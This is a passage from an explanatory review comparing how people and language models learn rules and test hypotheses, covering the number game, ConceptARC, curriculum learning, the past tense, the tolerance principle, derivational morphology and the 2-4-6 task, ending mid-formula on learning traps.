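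People and o1-mini differed most after a single example. Given 15, people judged nearby numbers and multiples of 5 somewhat likely to fit the rule, while o1-mini accepted little besides 15 itself. With two or three examples, o1-mini began to find mathematical rules, and with four it was about as close to the Bayesian model as people were. On a scale from 0 (identical answers) to 1 (maximum difference), the average distance from the Bayesian model was 0.36 for people and 0.56 for o1-mini.

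Bazigaran and Sohn then changed parts of the Bayesian model to see which version best described each learner. o1-mini's answers were closest to a version that ignores priors and picks the rule with the highest likelihood, at a distance of 0.42. After the example 15, that version accepts only 15, because no other rule gives the example as high a likelihood. People's answers were furthest from this version, at 0.66. Unlike in Tenenbaum's data, a version without the size principle described people about as well as the full model.

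The researchers conclude that o1-mini relies on maximum likelihood, but the prompt they gave it encouraged direct yes-or-no answers. A model that defaults to "no" in uncertain cases would produce much the same pattern. Three other models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-8B, generalised even less and showed less regular patterns.

In general, newer models answer more like people do, though a large gap remains. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026 on 258 psychology experiments. On experiments presented as text, the best model's answers had an average $R^2$ of 0.59 with people's mean answers, compared with 0.93 between two groups of people. Repeated runs of a model also gave nearly the same answer, without the variation found among people.

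Superior ability doesn't seem to explain the gap. In the 11 experiments that reported accuracy, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 73% and people 79%, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini also resembled people more in the experiments where it was more accurate relative to them. But the 258 experiments range from moral judgement to physical reasoning, and only a small part of them test concept learning, so we can't tell from the averages how today's models would answer after seeing only the number 15.

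### The rule behind a correct grid

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. Each example shows a grid of coloured squares before and after a change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. ConceptARC is a simpler set built around 16 basic ideas, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found a large gap between GPT-4 and people on ConceptARC. Reasoning models have since closed much of that gap in accuracy.

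A correct grid doesn't show which rule produced it, however. Mitchell (2026), in *On Evaluating Abstraction and Analogy in Humans and Machines*, argues that researchers should also test whether a system copes with variations of a task and how it arrives at its answers. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, a study on which Mitchell also worked, asked three models for their rule as well as the finished grid on all 480 ConceptARC tasks. The models received each grid either as an image or as a table of digits, with one digit for each colour. People had solved the same tasks from images in an earlier study. These are the shares of correct grids with a medium level of reasoning effort:

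| Solver | Digits | Image | Image, with Python tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | not tested | 73.0% | not tested |

The researchers then sorted the stated rules by hand. A rule was "correct-intended" if it used the idea the puzzle was about, "correct-unintended" if it fitted the examples in some other way, and "incorrect" if it didn't fit them.

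In two puzzles, models found shortcuts in digits that the researchers had meant only as labels for colours. In the first, the intended rule was to pick out the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the digits that appeared least often, sort them and return the second smallest, or the only one if there was just one. This rule fitted all the examples and gave the correct answer on the test grid. In the second puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by the digit for their colour, and remove the first two. This rule also fitted the examples, but it gave the wrong grid on the test.

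With digits as input, even the best models often stated unintended rules of this kind, and they captured the intended idea considerably less often than people did. Accuracy therefore overstated how well they understood the puzzles. With images as input, accuracy understated their understanding. A substantial share of the models' rules captured the intended idea, but the models failed to produce the right grid, often because they misjudged its size.

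Part of the difference between models and people may come from the input. Digits have an order that colours lack, so people who saw only colours couldn't have used Claude's or Gemini's rule. The examples also didn't show that the order of the digits was irrelevant. Classifying the rules required some judgement, and people had stated rules only for puzzles they had solved. In over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked, the model's answer grid matched its stated rule. This is good evidence that the rule and the answer are connected, though a model could have found the answer another way and then described a rule that fits it.

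Another way to detect an unintended rule is to test it on more grids. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built 1,600 new puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids, and gave them to models whose weights anyone can download. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the test grids, while the older Qwen3-32B solved 10.5%. But every model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If Qwen3.5-27B had solved either all or none of the grids in each puzzle, it would have solved all ten in about 63% of the puzzles. In many puzzles, then, it must have used a rule that worked for only some of the grids, or made mistakes in applying the right one.

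The models did best on puzzles about position and worst on those that required counting or comparing objects. Qwen3.5-27B solved 83% of the test grids for "centre" but only 33% for "count". Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' activations and found that puzzles clustered by the operation they required, such as recolouring or moving an object, rather than by the idea they were about, such as "inside and outside". The models seem to have learned general categories, but not mainly the ones the puzzles were designed around.

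## Rules with exceptions in people and networks

Many rules people learn are right in most cases but have exceptions. English verbs usually form the past tense with "-ed", but the past tense of "go" is "went". A learner who adds "-ed" to every verb has learned a false rule. It works for most verbs, though, so the learner needs to keep it and add the exceptions.

### Six ordinary bugs and two exceptions

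In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 207 people a small version of this problem. Each person sorted pictures of insects into "good bugs" and "bad bugs" and saw the right answer after each try. Wing shape, body pattern and type of antennae each had two versions, which made eight kinds of bug. Sorting by one feature, such as the wings, was right for six kinds and wrong for the other two. This is Type V of Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins's six problem types.

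Everyone had 240 trials in five blocks of 48, and 60 of the 240 bugs were exceptions. Only the order differed. In the mixed order, every block had 12 exceptions. In the simple-first order, the blocks had 0, 6, 12, 18 and then 24 exceptions, and in the complex-first order the number fell from 24 to 0. Everyone then took a short test without feedback. The researchers also trained 207 small networks, one for each person, on the same bugs in the same order, with one step of gradient descent after each bug.

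To identify each learner's strategy, the researchers compared its answers in each block with those that ten strategies would give. These included using the rule alone, using the rule with both exceptions, relying on another feature and guessing. In block 3 of the mixed order, 47.6% of people were using the rule alone, and 25.4% were using the rule with its exceptions. In the first block, people got only 44% of the exceptions right, which is worse than guessing, as it would be if many of them applied the rule to every bug. The networks' accuracy on exceptions also fell to 44% around the seventieth bug.

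The networks' early errors fit the simplicity bias of gradient descent. Each of the other two features matches the right answer for four of the eight kinds of bug, so neither is useful alone. A network has to combine all three features to classify every bug correctly.

These are the shares of learners using each strategy at the final test:

| Order | People, rule and exceptions | Networks, rule and exceptions | People, rule alone | Networks, rule alone |
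|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple first | 65.3% | 51.4% | 22.2% | 19.4% |
| Mixed | 44.4% | 41.3% | 30.2% | 39.7% |
| Complex first | 19.4% | 29.2% | 56.9% | 58.3% |

The 21-point gap between people in the simple-first and mixed orders is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 36 points. The networks gained less from the simple-first order. Compared with the mixed order, it raised their accuracy on exceptions by about 7 percentage points but lowered their accuracy on ordinary bugs by about 2, whereas people improved on both.

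The networks resemble people partly because the researchers fitted them to human data. They tried 35 combinations of learning rate and random noise in the hidden units, and kept the one whose accuracy best matched people's. They also fitted a lapse rate of 0.30, so the simulated learner answered at random on 30% of trials. The similar learning curves are therefore weak evidence that people learn as the networks do. The benefit of the simple-first order is better supported, because it appeared in 34 of the 35 combinations.

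Some of the difference between 65.3% and 19.4% may also reflect what people had seen last. Just before the test, people in the simple-first order saw a block that was half exceptions, while people in the complex-first order saw a block with none. When the researchers gave every network an extra block with the usual 12 exceptions, the benefit of the simple-first order shrank from 6.3 to 4.0 points, and the harm from the complex-first order disappeared. They didn't run this control on people.

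Learning the exceptions may not erase the early rule. In an earlier study, *From simple to complex* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 87 people learned to classify bees and then did so with one feature hidden. One analysis covered 20 people who had mastered a task that allowed a simple rule based on any of the three features. The more they had relied on a feature while learning, the more they relied on it with incomplete information.

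### Why order might matter

Rubruck and colleagues propose that a learner who has learned to rely on the wings stops representing the other features, and then has trouble using them again. In a network, a hidden unit that barely responds to a feature also produces a weak gradient for it, so counterexamples have little effect on the weights that need to change. In their account, increasing the share of exceptions helps the learner recover the discarded features.

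The researchers measured how much a network had discarded by its *participation ratio*:

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Each $\lambda_i$ measures how much the hidden units' responses to the eight bugs vary along one independent direction. The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and 2 if it is split equally between two. Networks ended with a ratio of 2.37 after the simple-first order and 2.27 after the mixed order. Those with higher ratios did better on exceptions, with a correlation of 0.70. This doesn't establish the cause, because a network that has learned the exceptions must represent them differently from ordinary bugs, which could itself raise the ratio.

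A second experiment tested the account more directly. Another 1,027 people, and a network for each, first learned about a different set of bugs. The answer depended on one feature for some learners and on the XOR of two features for others. The networks' participation ratio was 1.09 after the one-feature task and 2.93 after the XOR task. The people and networks then learned the original task in either the simple-first or the mixed order. If the account is right, the simple-first order should help most after the one-feature task, because those learners have more to recover.

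The simple-first order raised the networks' accuracy on exceptions by 5.1 points after the one-feature task and 1.8 points after XOR. After the one-feature task, 78.8% of people in the simple-first order used the rule with its exceptions in the last block, compared with 41.7% in the mixed order. After XOR, the shares were 73.4% and 51.4%. The networks' learning rate and noise were the same as in the first experiment, so nobody had tuned them to produce this result.

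In another control, the researchers froze the networks' hidden layer so that the representation of the bugs couldn't change. The earlier task then made no difference to how much the simple-first order helped, as the account predicts. But that order still improved accuracy on exceptions by about 11 points, more than in the ordinary networks, even though the frozen networks had lost no features. The frozen networks started from larger weights, so the two gains aren't strictly comparable. Even so, lost features may explain why some learners benefit more than others but may not be the only reason that order helps.

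The evidence about people's representations is indirect because the researchers measured reaction times, not brain activity. In the mixed order, people spent no longer on exceptions than on ordinary bugs during the first two blocks, but about 8% to 11% longer after that. This suggests that they treated the two alike at first.

### Why transformers gained nothing from order

The transformers that Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield trained did no better with one order than the other. Neither study tested why the networks' results differ, but the studies' designs differ in several ways that might explain it.

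The transformers lost their first strategy while learning a different one. In the bug task, the exceptions add to the rule instead of replacing it, and half of the last block in the simple-first order still consisted of ordinary bugs, so the networks kept training on what they had learned first. In the complex-first order, training on exceptions stopped and the networks forgot them, much as the transformers had forgotten their first strategy.

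The bug networks also trained far less, on 240 bugs each instead of 640,000 sequences. If a training order mainly speeds up learning, its effect would show in a short run but might disappear after a long one. Rubruck and colleagues added noise to the hidden units, partly because earlier theory predicted that order would matter under those conditions. The benefit was small, at about 4 points after the balanced block. The two results don't conflict, because gradually increasing the number of counterexamples can help a small network add exceptions to a rule, even if other training orders cause forgetting.

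### Why children say "goed"

Children learning English face the same problem with verbs, and no one arranges the examples for them. Many children say "went" at first and later start saying "goed" as well, which psychologists call *over-regularisation*. This is good evidence of generalisation, because adults don't say "goed", so children are unlikely to have copied it. However, Marcus and colleagues reported in 1992 that the typical child made this error only about 2.5% of the time, based on more than 11,000 irregular past-tense forms produced by 83 children.

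The child may have learned the rule "add -ed" and applied it too widely. But in 1986, the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland showed that a network could make similar errors without containing a separate rule. The network received a coded version of a verb's sound and produced the sound of its past tense, using the same connections for regular and irregular verbs. They first trained it on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then added 410 others, most of them regular. Its performance on the irregular verbs fell, with errors much like "goed", and then recovered.

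Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988) that the training schedule had produced the fall. Children do not suddenly learn many regular verbs just before the errors begin. The network also gave bizarre answers for some new verbs, such as "membled" as the past tense of "mail". Because it received only the sounds of verbs, it couldn't give "ring" and "wring" different past tenses.

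Pinker and Prince favoured two mechanisms, a memory for irregular forms and a rule for the rest. A remembered form such as "went" blocks the rule. If a child doesn't recall "went" in time, they apply the rule and say "goed". This explains why a child can use both forms in the same week, and why the errors fade as memory for "went" gets stronger.

Later networks overcame some of the objections. In the early 1990s, Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman trained networks with a hidden layer that over-regularised verbs, without suddenly adding many regular verbs to the training data. In 2018, Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell showed that a more modern network learned nearly all of its training verbs and handled most new regular ones correctly. But in 2019, Maria Corkery and colleagues found that such networks' answers for invented verbs changed with the random starting weights. Even when averaged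 over many runs, the answers matched people's less closely than those of an older rule-based model did. These studies show that networks can learn the English past tense, but not that they learn it as children do.

### How many exceptions a rule can survive

Neither side of this dispute had said exactly how many exceptions would stop a child from adopting a rule. The linguist Charles Yang proposed an answer, the *tolerance principle*. If a child knows $N$ words to which a rule could apply, and $e$ of them are exceptions, the child adopts the rule when

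$$e \le \frac{N}{\ln N}$$

where $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. For 100 words, this allows 21 exceptions.

The formula comes from an assumption about search time. Yang supposes that a speaker with a rule checks a list of exceptions, from the most common to the rarest, before applying the rule. A regular verb therefore has to wait for $e$ checks. A speaker without a rule keeps all $N$ words on one list. If word frequencies follow a Zipf distribution with exponent 1, the word at rank $r$ has probability $1/(rH_N)$, where $H_N = 1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/N$. The average number of checks is then

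$$\sum_{r=1}^{N} r \cdot \frac{1}{r H_N} = \frac{N}{H_N} \approx \frac{N}{\ln N}$$

The rule saves time only if the list of exceptions is shorter than this limit. Like description length, this method compares a rule and its exceptions with a full list, but it counts search steps instead of bits.

| Words known | Exceptions allowed | Share of the words |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 40% |
| 100 | 21 | 21% |
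| 1,000 | 144 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 1,085 | 11% |

A small vocabulary can therefore tolerate a larger share of exceptions, which would help young children find rules early. Yang applied the formula to Adam, a child whose speech researchers had recorded over several years. Adam had used about 300 verbs by the time of his first recorded over-regularisation, and 57 of them were irregular. The formula allows about 53 exceptions. The two numbers are close, but taken literally, the formula means that Adam should not yet have had the rule.

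Kathryn Schuler, Yang and Elissa Newport tested the principle in 2016 by teaching children and adults nine invented nouns. For nine nouns, the principle allows up to four exceptions. When five nouns took the regular plural and four were exceptions, children used the regular ending for almost all new nouns. When three were regular and six were exceptions, they rarely used it. But adults used the regular ending about as often as they had heard it. The children's results fit the principle, but they also fit a simpler one, that children adopt whatever pattern covers more than half of the words.

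The principle's critics include the linguists Adele Goldberg and Vsevolod Kapatsinski. The threshold's justification depends on the assumption that speakers check words one by one, which is doubtful. A sharp threshold also fits badly with patterns that people extend to some new words but not others. And the result depends on which words a researcher counts, which matters a good deal in a case as close as Adam's.

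The formula also treats exceptions as an unstructured list, but irregular verbs often resemble one another. Although "-ed" is far more common, people often judge "splang" to be the past tense of the invented verb "spling" because "sing" and "ring" become "sang" and "rang". This is generalisation by analogy, in which the learner compares a new word with similar words in memory.

### Rules or analogies in a language model

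*Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a language model extends word forms by rule or by analogy. It uses English nouns formed by adding "-ity" or "-ness" to adjectives. Adjectives ending in "-able" usually take "-ity" ("availability") and those ending in "-ish" take "-ness" ("selfishness"), so rules and analogies predict the same answers. Adjectives ending in "-ive" and "-ous" vary in which suffix they take, so the predictions can differ.

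The researchers studied GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion weights, because its training text is public. They fitted two simpler models to the relevant words in that text. One forms rules about word endings and applies the most reliable rule that fits. The other keeps every word and gives each ending $o$ a score for a new adjective $x$:

$$S_o(x) = \sum_{j \in o} n_j \, s(x,j)$$

Here $s(x,j)$ is how similar $x$ sounds to a stored adjective $j$ that takes that ending, and $n_j$ is either 1 for every word or the number of times the noun formed from $j$ occurs in the text. The model predicts the ending with the higher score.

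For the invented adjective "pepulative", the rule model predicts "pepulativity", because "-ity" is the usual ending after "-tive". The analogy model makes the same prediction if it counts each word once. But "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training text and "manipulativity" only 26 times, so when the analogy model weights words by frequency, it predicts "pepulativeness", as does GPT-J.

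The researchers invented 50 adjectives of each kind and asked 22 English speakers which noun they preferred. The table shows how often each simple model agreed with GPT-J and with the form that most people chose:

| Model | GPT-J, "-ive" | GPT-J, "-ous" | People, "-ive" | People, "-ous" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, each word counted once | 65.8% | 65.7% | 72% | 56% |
| Rules, weighted by frequency | 66.2% | 61.3% | 68% | 52% |
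| Analogy, each word counted once | 62.2% | 61.0% | 76% | 64% |
| Analogy, weighted by frequency | 68.8% | 70.3% | 70% | 52% |

The analogy model that weighted words by frequency matched GPT-J best, but for words ending in "-ive" its lead over the frequency-weighted rule model was not statistically significant. People were closest to the analogy model that counted each word once. They seem to be influenced more by how many different words follow a pattern than by how often they have met each one.

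Hofmann and colleagues then looked at words in GPT-J's training data. If GPT-J formed regular nouns by rule, its confidence in a noun shouldn't depend on how often that noun had occurred. Yet in all ten classes of adjective they tested, including almost perfectly regular ones, GPT-J was more confident about nouns that had occurred more than 100 times than about those that had occurred ten times or fewer. The effect was larger in classes where the two endings compete. In the study's 2024 preprint, they compare this to the history of English verbs, in which common ones such as "say" and "take" kept their irregular past tenses while rare ones such as "writhe" and "flay" became regular.

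The researchers conclude that GPT-J doesn't use rules for these nouns, even regular ones. The frequency effect counts against the kind of rule Pinker and Prince describe, whose outputs the speaker doesn't store. It is less decisive against a mixture of rules and memory. A network could learn a general pattern and also remember common words, since remembering them helps it predict text.

GPT-4 is more capable than GPT-J, but its answers were no closer to people's. GPT-J's answers matched most people's on 63% of the "-ive" words and 50% of the "-ous" words, while GPT-4's matched on 44% and 40%. With 50 words of each kind, GPT-4's scores could be due to chance.

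In Ravindran's *Q&As with Janet B. Pierrehumbert* (2025), Pierrehumbert, who worked on the study, suggested that language models need so much training data partly because they don't build a vocabulary as people do. People also recognise the parts of rare words, and rated words like "precancellation" as more familiar than equally rare words without recognisable parts. GPT-J showed no such difference. A learner that can reuse parts in this way could plausibly need fewer examples, but the study didn't test this by varying the amount of training data.

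## Testing a guess and failing to refute it

In most of the experiments so far, someone other than the learner chose the examples. Outside the laboratory, people often choose their own, as when a mechanic decides which part to check next. Their choices depend on what they already believe, so people who believe a false rule may miss the counterexamples that would correct it.

### The 2-4-6 task

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind. To discover the rule, they wrote down other sets of three numbers, giving a reason for each, and after each set he told them whether it fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. If they were wrong, he told them and they carried on, for up to 45 minutes.

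The rule was "three numbers in increasing order". Most students thought of something narrower, such as "numbers that go up by two". Only six announced the right rule on their first attempt, 22 announced a wrong one, and one never announced a rule. Before that first attempt, the six had tried eight triples on average and the 22 had tried 3.7.

The first guess was reasonable because, under the size principle, the triple 2, 4, 6 favours a narrow rule. But that principle doesn't apply to triples the student picks. The answer to 8, 10, 12 is yes under both "goes up by two" and "increasing", so it can't distinguish the two rules.

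A "no" doesn't necessarily help either. The triple 6, 4, 2 breaks the hidden rule, but it also breaks "goes up by two", so the "no" is consistent with the guess. Only a triple that breaks the guess and still gets a "yes", such as 2, 4, 7, can refute it.

To measure how students tested their guesses, Wason compared each reason they gave with the triple it was for and with every later triple, then divided the number of conflicts by the number of matches. The ratio averaged 1.79 for the six students who were right at their first announcement and 0.24 for the 22 who were wrong. Fifteen of those 22 never wrote down a triple that conflicted with any of their reasons.

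The ratio also rises when students change their minds. Suppose a student tests "goes up by two" with 8, 10, 12, then "goes up by three" with 1, 4, 7, then "goes up by four" with 1, 5, 9. Each triple fits the guess it was meant to test but conflicts with every earlier guess, which gives three conflicts and three matches, a ratio of 1. Eight such guesses in a row would give a ratio of 3.5. The successful students' high ratio therefore shows that they considered more possibilities, but not necessarily that they tried to refute their own guesses.

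Students didn't always drop a rule after being told it was wrong. In more than half of the cases, the next triple still fitted the rejected rule. One student announced that the middle number was the mean of the other two. After three more triples, the student announced the same rule in different words, saying that the third number was the second plus the difference between the first two.

### When a test that fits the guess can refute it

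Psychologists came to cite the experiment as evidence of *confirmation bias*, a tendency to look for support for a belief instead of evidence against it. In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) argued that this interpretation confuses looking for support with *positive testing*, which means trying cases that should fit if the guess is right. The students mostly did positive testing. Whether a positive test can refute the guess depends on how the guess relates to the true rule, which the learner doesn't know.

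Take the guess "goes up by two" and three possible true rules:

| True rule | Fits the guess but gets "no" | Breaks the guess but gets "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | no such triple | 2, 4, 7 |
| Consecutive even numbers, in order | 1, 3, 5 | no such triple |
| Any three even numbers | 1, 3, 5 | 4, 6, 2 |

Wason designed his task to match the top row, where the true rule is broader than the guess. Every triple that goes up by two is also increasing, so positive tests always get a yes. In the middle row, the true rule is narrower than the guess, and only positive tests can refute the guess. A student who tried only triples that broke the guess, such as 2, 4, 7 or 9, 5, 1, would hear "no" every time and might wrongly conclude that the guess was right. In the bottom row, the two rules partly overlap, and either kind of test can refute the guess.

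Positive testing often makes sense when the property in question is rare, because it can expose a rule's errors sooner. Suppose that 100 people in a population of 10,000 will develop a disease, and a doctor's rule picks out 100 people, of whom 80 will develop it. Following up one of those 100 people has a 20% chance of exposing an error. Following up one of the other 9,900 has a 0.2% chance, because only 20 of them will develop the disease.

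Klayman and Ha also describe a version of the 2-4-6 task by Tweney and colleagues that is evidence against the idea that people are generally reluctant to face refutation. Instead of "yes" and "no", the experimenter called increasing triples "DAX" and all others "MED". People solved this version much more often, although they tested even fewer triples that broke their guess about DAX. They treated DAX and MED as two rules and ran positive tests of each, and a triple they expected to be MED could turn out to be DAX. The logic of the task was the same, so the way people represented the problem had apparently held them back in the original version.

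The instructions in the original experiment may have contributed too. Wason asked students to use as few triples as possible, and later studies that Klayman and Ha cite found that people test more widely when they have enough tries and no pressure to finish quickly.

### Language models guess hidden number rules

Language models behave similarly. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted the task for models by replacing the single hidden rule with 16 rules. They paired each rule with starting triples that also fitted three of the others. For example, −11, −31, −41 fits "descending", "all negative", "all end in 1" and "the last number is the smallest". In each of 80 games, the model alternated for 45 rounds between stating its current guess and testing a triple. It was told whether the triple fitted, but not whether the guess was right. A game counted as solved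 if any guess was correct.

The researchers tested eight models, three of them both with and without a "thinking" mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, for a total of 11 configurations. Success rates ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without thinking to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every model tried more triples that fitted its current guess than triples that didn't. The ratio of non-fitting to fitting triples ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, and models with higher ratios tended to solve more games.

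But turning on the thinking mode raised Qwen3-14B's success from 23% to 34% while its ratio fell from 0.72 to 0.19. Success also rose and the ratio also fell for the other two Qwen3 models. Thinking evidently helped the models in some way other than by making them test outside their guesses, perhaps by improving their guesses.

Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two remedies that psychologists had developed for people. One, "Think-in-Opposites", told the model to pick a feature of the example and test a triple with the opposite feature. The other, "Dual-Goal", used the DAX and MED labels. These are the results for the models that used thinking, with the ratio in brackets:

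| Model | No remedy | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 21% (0.15) | 36% (0.35) | 40% (0.55) |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% (0.19) | 48% (0.26) | 58% (0.40) |
| Qwen3-32B | 41% (0.14) | 61% (0.54) | 60% (0.77) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 35% (0.32) | 46% (0.48) | 50% (0.61) |
| QwQ-32B | 50% (0.36) | 59% (0.37) | 58% (0.81) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% (0.66) | 78% (0.75) | 78% (0.77) |

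Jhaveri and colleagues' headline result is that average success rose from 42% to 56% across the two remedies, but this holds only for the models in the table. For models run without thinking, average success was 19%. Think-in-Opposites raised it by about 6 points and Dual-Goal lowered it by 6, and neither changed the ratio significantly.

The remedies also didn't help with every rule. Dual-Goal raised Gemini's success rate from 40% to 93% on rules about positive and negative numbers, but lowered it from 87% to 53% on rules about odd and even numbers. Each of these figures comes from only 15 games.

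It isn't clear that the extra refuting tests caused the improvement. Think-in-Opposites includes instructions for interpreting the answer as well as for choosing what to test, and QwQ-32B improved by 9 points although its ratio hardly changed. In a separate, easier experiment, the researchers gave three models a list of 12 candidate rules and said that all were equally likely. Think-in-Opposites doubled Qwen3-14B's ratio, from 0.87 to 1.91, but its success rate stayed at 79%. The researchers suggest that testing could make less difference because the task was easier.

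The ratio also counts every positive test as a sign of bias, but Klayman and Ha argued that a positive test can refute a guess. If the hidden rule is "all end in 1" and the model guesses "descending", the triple 9, 6, 3 fits the guess but gets a "no", which refutes it. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this, but answer that their hidden rules are generally broad. Rules such as "contains at least one odd number" are broad, but "all end in 1" and "all cube numbers" are less so.

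Finally, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models on tests the models had proposed when given the Think-in-Opposites instruction, so that they would test more widely without it. Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 41% to 64% on unfamiliar rules, and from 57% to 77% on a different task, working out which objects switch on a machine. The smaller Qwen3-8B did not improve significantly on either task, but it became better at correcting its own wrong answers to hard mathematics problems.

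### Language models guess hidden categories

In *FALSIFYBENCH*, Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) designed their games so that the player's early guesses would usually be too narrow. The player sees three items from a small category, such as three vertebrates, and has to find a hidden larger category that includes them, such as "animal". On each turn, the player either tests three new items or guesses the category, and is told the result. Each of 12 models played 100 games of up to 20 turns, and a separate copy of the same model judged the items and guesses.

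Models that reason at length before answering generally did better than those that answer directly. GPT-5.2-Chat solved 75% of its games and GPT-OSS-120B solved 68%. The best model that answered directly, DeepSeek-V3.1, solved 41%. But small reasoning models did worst, with Qwen3.5-9B solving 21% and GPT-5-Nano 12%.

The stronger reasoning models also relied less on positive tests, which made up 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests and 66% to 82% of those by models that answered directly. Across the 12 models, the correlation between success and the share of positive tests was −0.78. To check whether positive tests were less useful here, Bertolazzi and colleagues had GPT-5-Mini compare each guess with the hidden category. For almost every model, the guess was too narrow on more than half of the turns, so positive tests couldn't refute it on those turns.

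The same pattern appeared within models. In the games GPT-5.2-Chat solved, 20% of its tests were positive, compared with 50% in the games it failed. The category probably explains part of this difference, since "artifact" (any man-made object) was the hardest category for every model and also the one where they ran the most positive tests. The copy that acted as referee made some judging mistakes, but these seem to have mattered little, because they didn't predict which games a model lost.

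In one of its failures, GPT-5.2-Chat made mistakes other than testing too narrowly. The hidden category was "artifact", and the starting items were a relay, a primary coil and a solenoid. The model first guessed devices with electromagnetic coils, then tested a capacitor, a resistor and a diode, and then a gear, a spring and a pulley. All of them fitted, so it correctly widened its guess each time. But it then widened its guess too far, to "tangible physical objects", and when that proved wrong it started trying rules about spelling and syllables. It tested "chair, car, computer" for the rule "contains the letter o" and was told that they fitted. This refuted the rule, because neither "chair" nor "car" contains an o, but the model announced it anyway. Later tests showed that a desk, a sofa and a lamp fitted and that a cat, a dog and a bird did not, but the model never guessed "man-made objects".

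GPT-5.2-Chat made guesses about spelling or sound in 92% of the games it failed. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that the stronger models made such guesses significantly more often in failed games than in successful ones. Part of the difference comes from game length, since GPT-5.2-Chat solved games in under six turns on average, while failed games lasted 20 turns and left far more time for strange guesses. In failed games, models also made more guesses that partly overlapped with the hidden category. For example, "carnivore" partly overlaps with "animal" because many animals aren't carnivores and some carnivores are plants.

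### How far the comparison with people goes

Jhaveri and colleagues count 21 of the 29 students in the original experiment (72%) as eventually finding the rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 73% is almost the same, but it measures something different. The students had one rule to find, chose when to announce a guess and were told whether it was right. Gemini had 16 rules to find, had to guess every round and was never told whether a guess was right, but it could make 45 guesses. The models' results include nothing comparable to the students' 21% success rate at their first announcement, because a model had to state its first guess before it had tested anything.

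The ratios aren't comparable either, because the students' ratio compared each reason with all later triples, while the models' ratio compares each triple only with the latest guess. A model that kept changing its guess and tested only triples that fitted the new one would score 0, but a student who did the same could score above 1. FalsifyBench uses a different measure, in which the referee model decides whether the player meant to confirm or refute its guess.

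Neither of the 2026 studies tested people on its new games, so they can't show whether people or models test more widely. They show that models share the students' tendency to test cases that fit the current guess, and that in both groups, those who do this less succeed more often. Some of this correlation comes from the task itself, because a learner whose guess is too narrow can't correct it without testing a case outside it or being told that it is wrong. Stronger models have also come out since, so the models' success rates are somewhat dated.

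### When a test can hurt

In all of these games, a wrong test uses up only a turn. Outside them, testing a belief can be unpleasant or dangerous. Someone who gets sick after eating a mushroom will probably avoid similar ones, and so never find out which of them are safe. In experiments published in 2018, the psychologists Alexander Rich and Todd Gureckis studied this kind of *learning trap*, a false belief that persists despite long experience. People repeatedly decided whether to approach or avoid things that differed in several features. They got a reward for approaching a harmless thing, a loss for approaching a harmful one, and neither for avoiding one. Harm depended on a combination of two features, but many people settled on a rule about one feature and avoided harmless things as well. Several changes meant to prevent this didn't reliably work.

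To see why the belief lasts, suppose mushrooms are striped or plain and tall or short, with all four kinds equally common, and only the tall striped ones are harmful. Eating a harmless mushroom earns 1 point, eating a harmful one loses 3, and leaving a mushroom alone earns nothing. Someone who pays attention only to stripes will lose an average of 1 point per striped mushroom eaten, because half of them earn 1 and half lose 3, so avoiding them all seems sensible. That person then eats only plain mushrooms, which are all harmless, so every meal is consistent with the false rule that all striped mushrooms are harmful. Following this rule earns an average of 0.5 points per mushroom found, while following the correct one would earn 0.75.

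In the top row of the earlier table, the person's idea of which mushrooms are safe is too narrow. Every mushroom they eat is a positive test, meaning one that their idea says is safe. A short striped mushroom would refute the idea because it is safe and the idea excludes it, but they never try one.

Reinforcement-learning agents can fall into the same trap. A simple agent keeps an estimate $Q$ of how much each action is worth, and after taking an action and receiving reward $r$, it updates that action's estimate:

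$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q)$$

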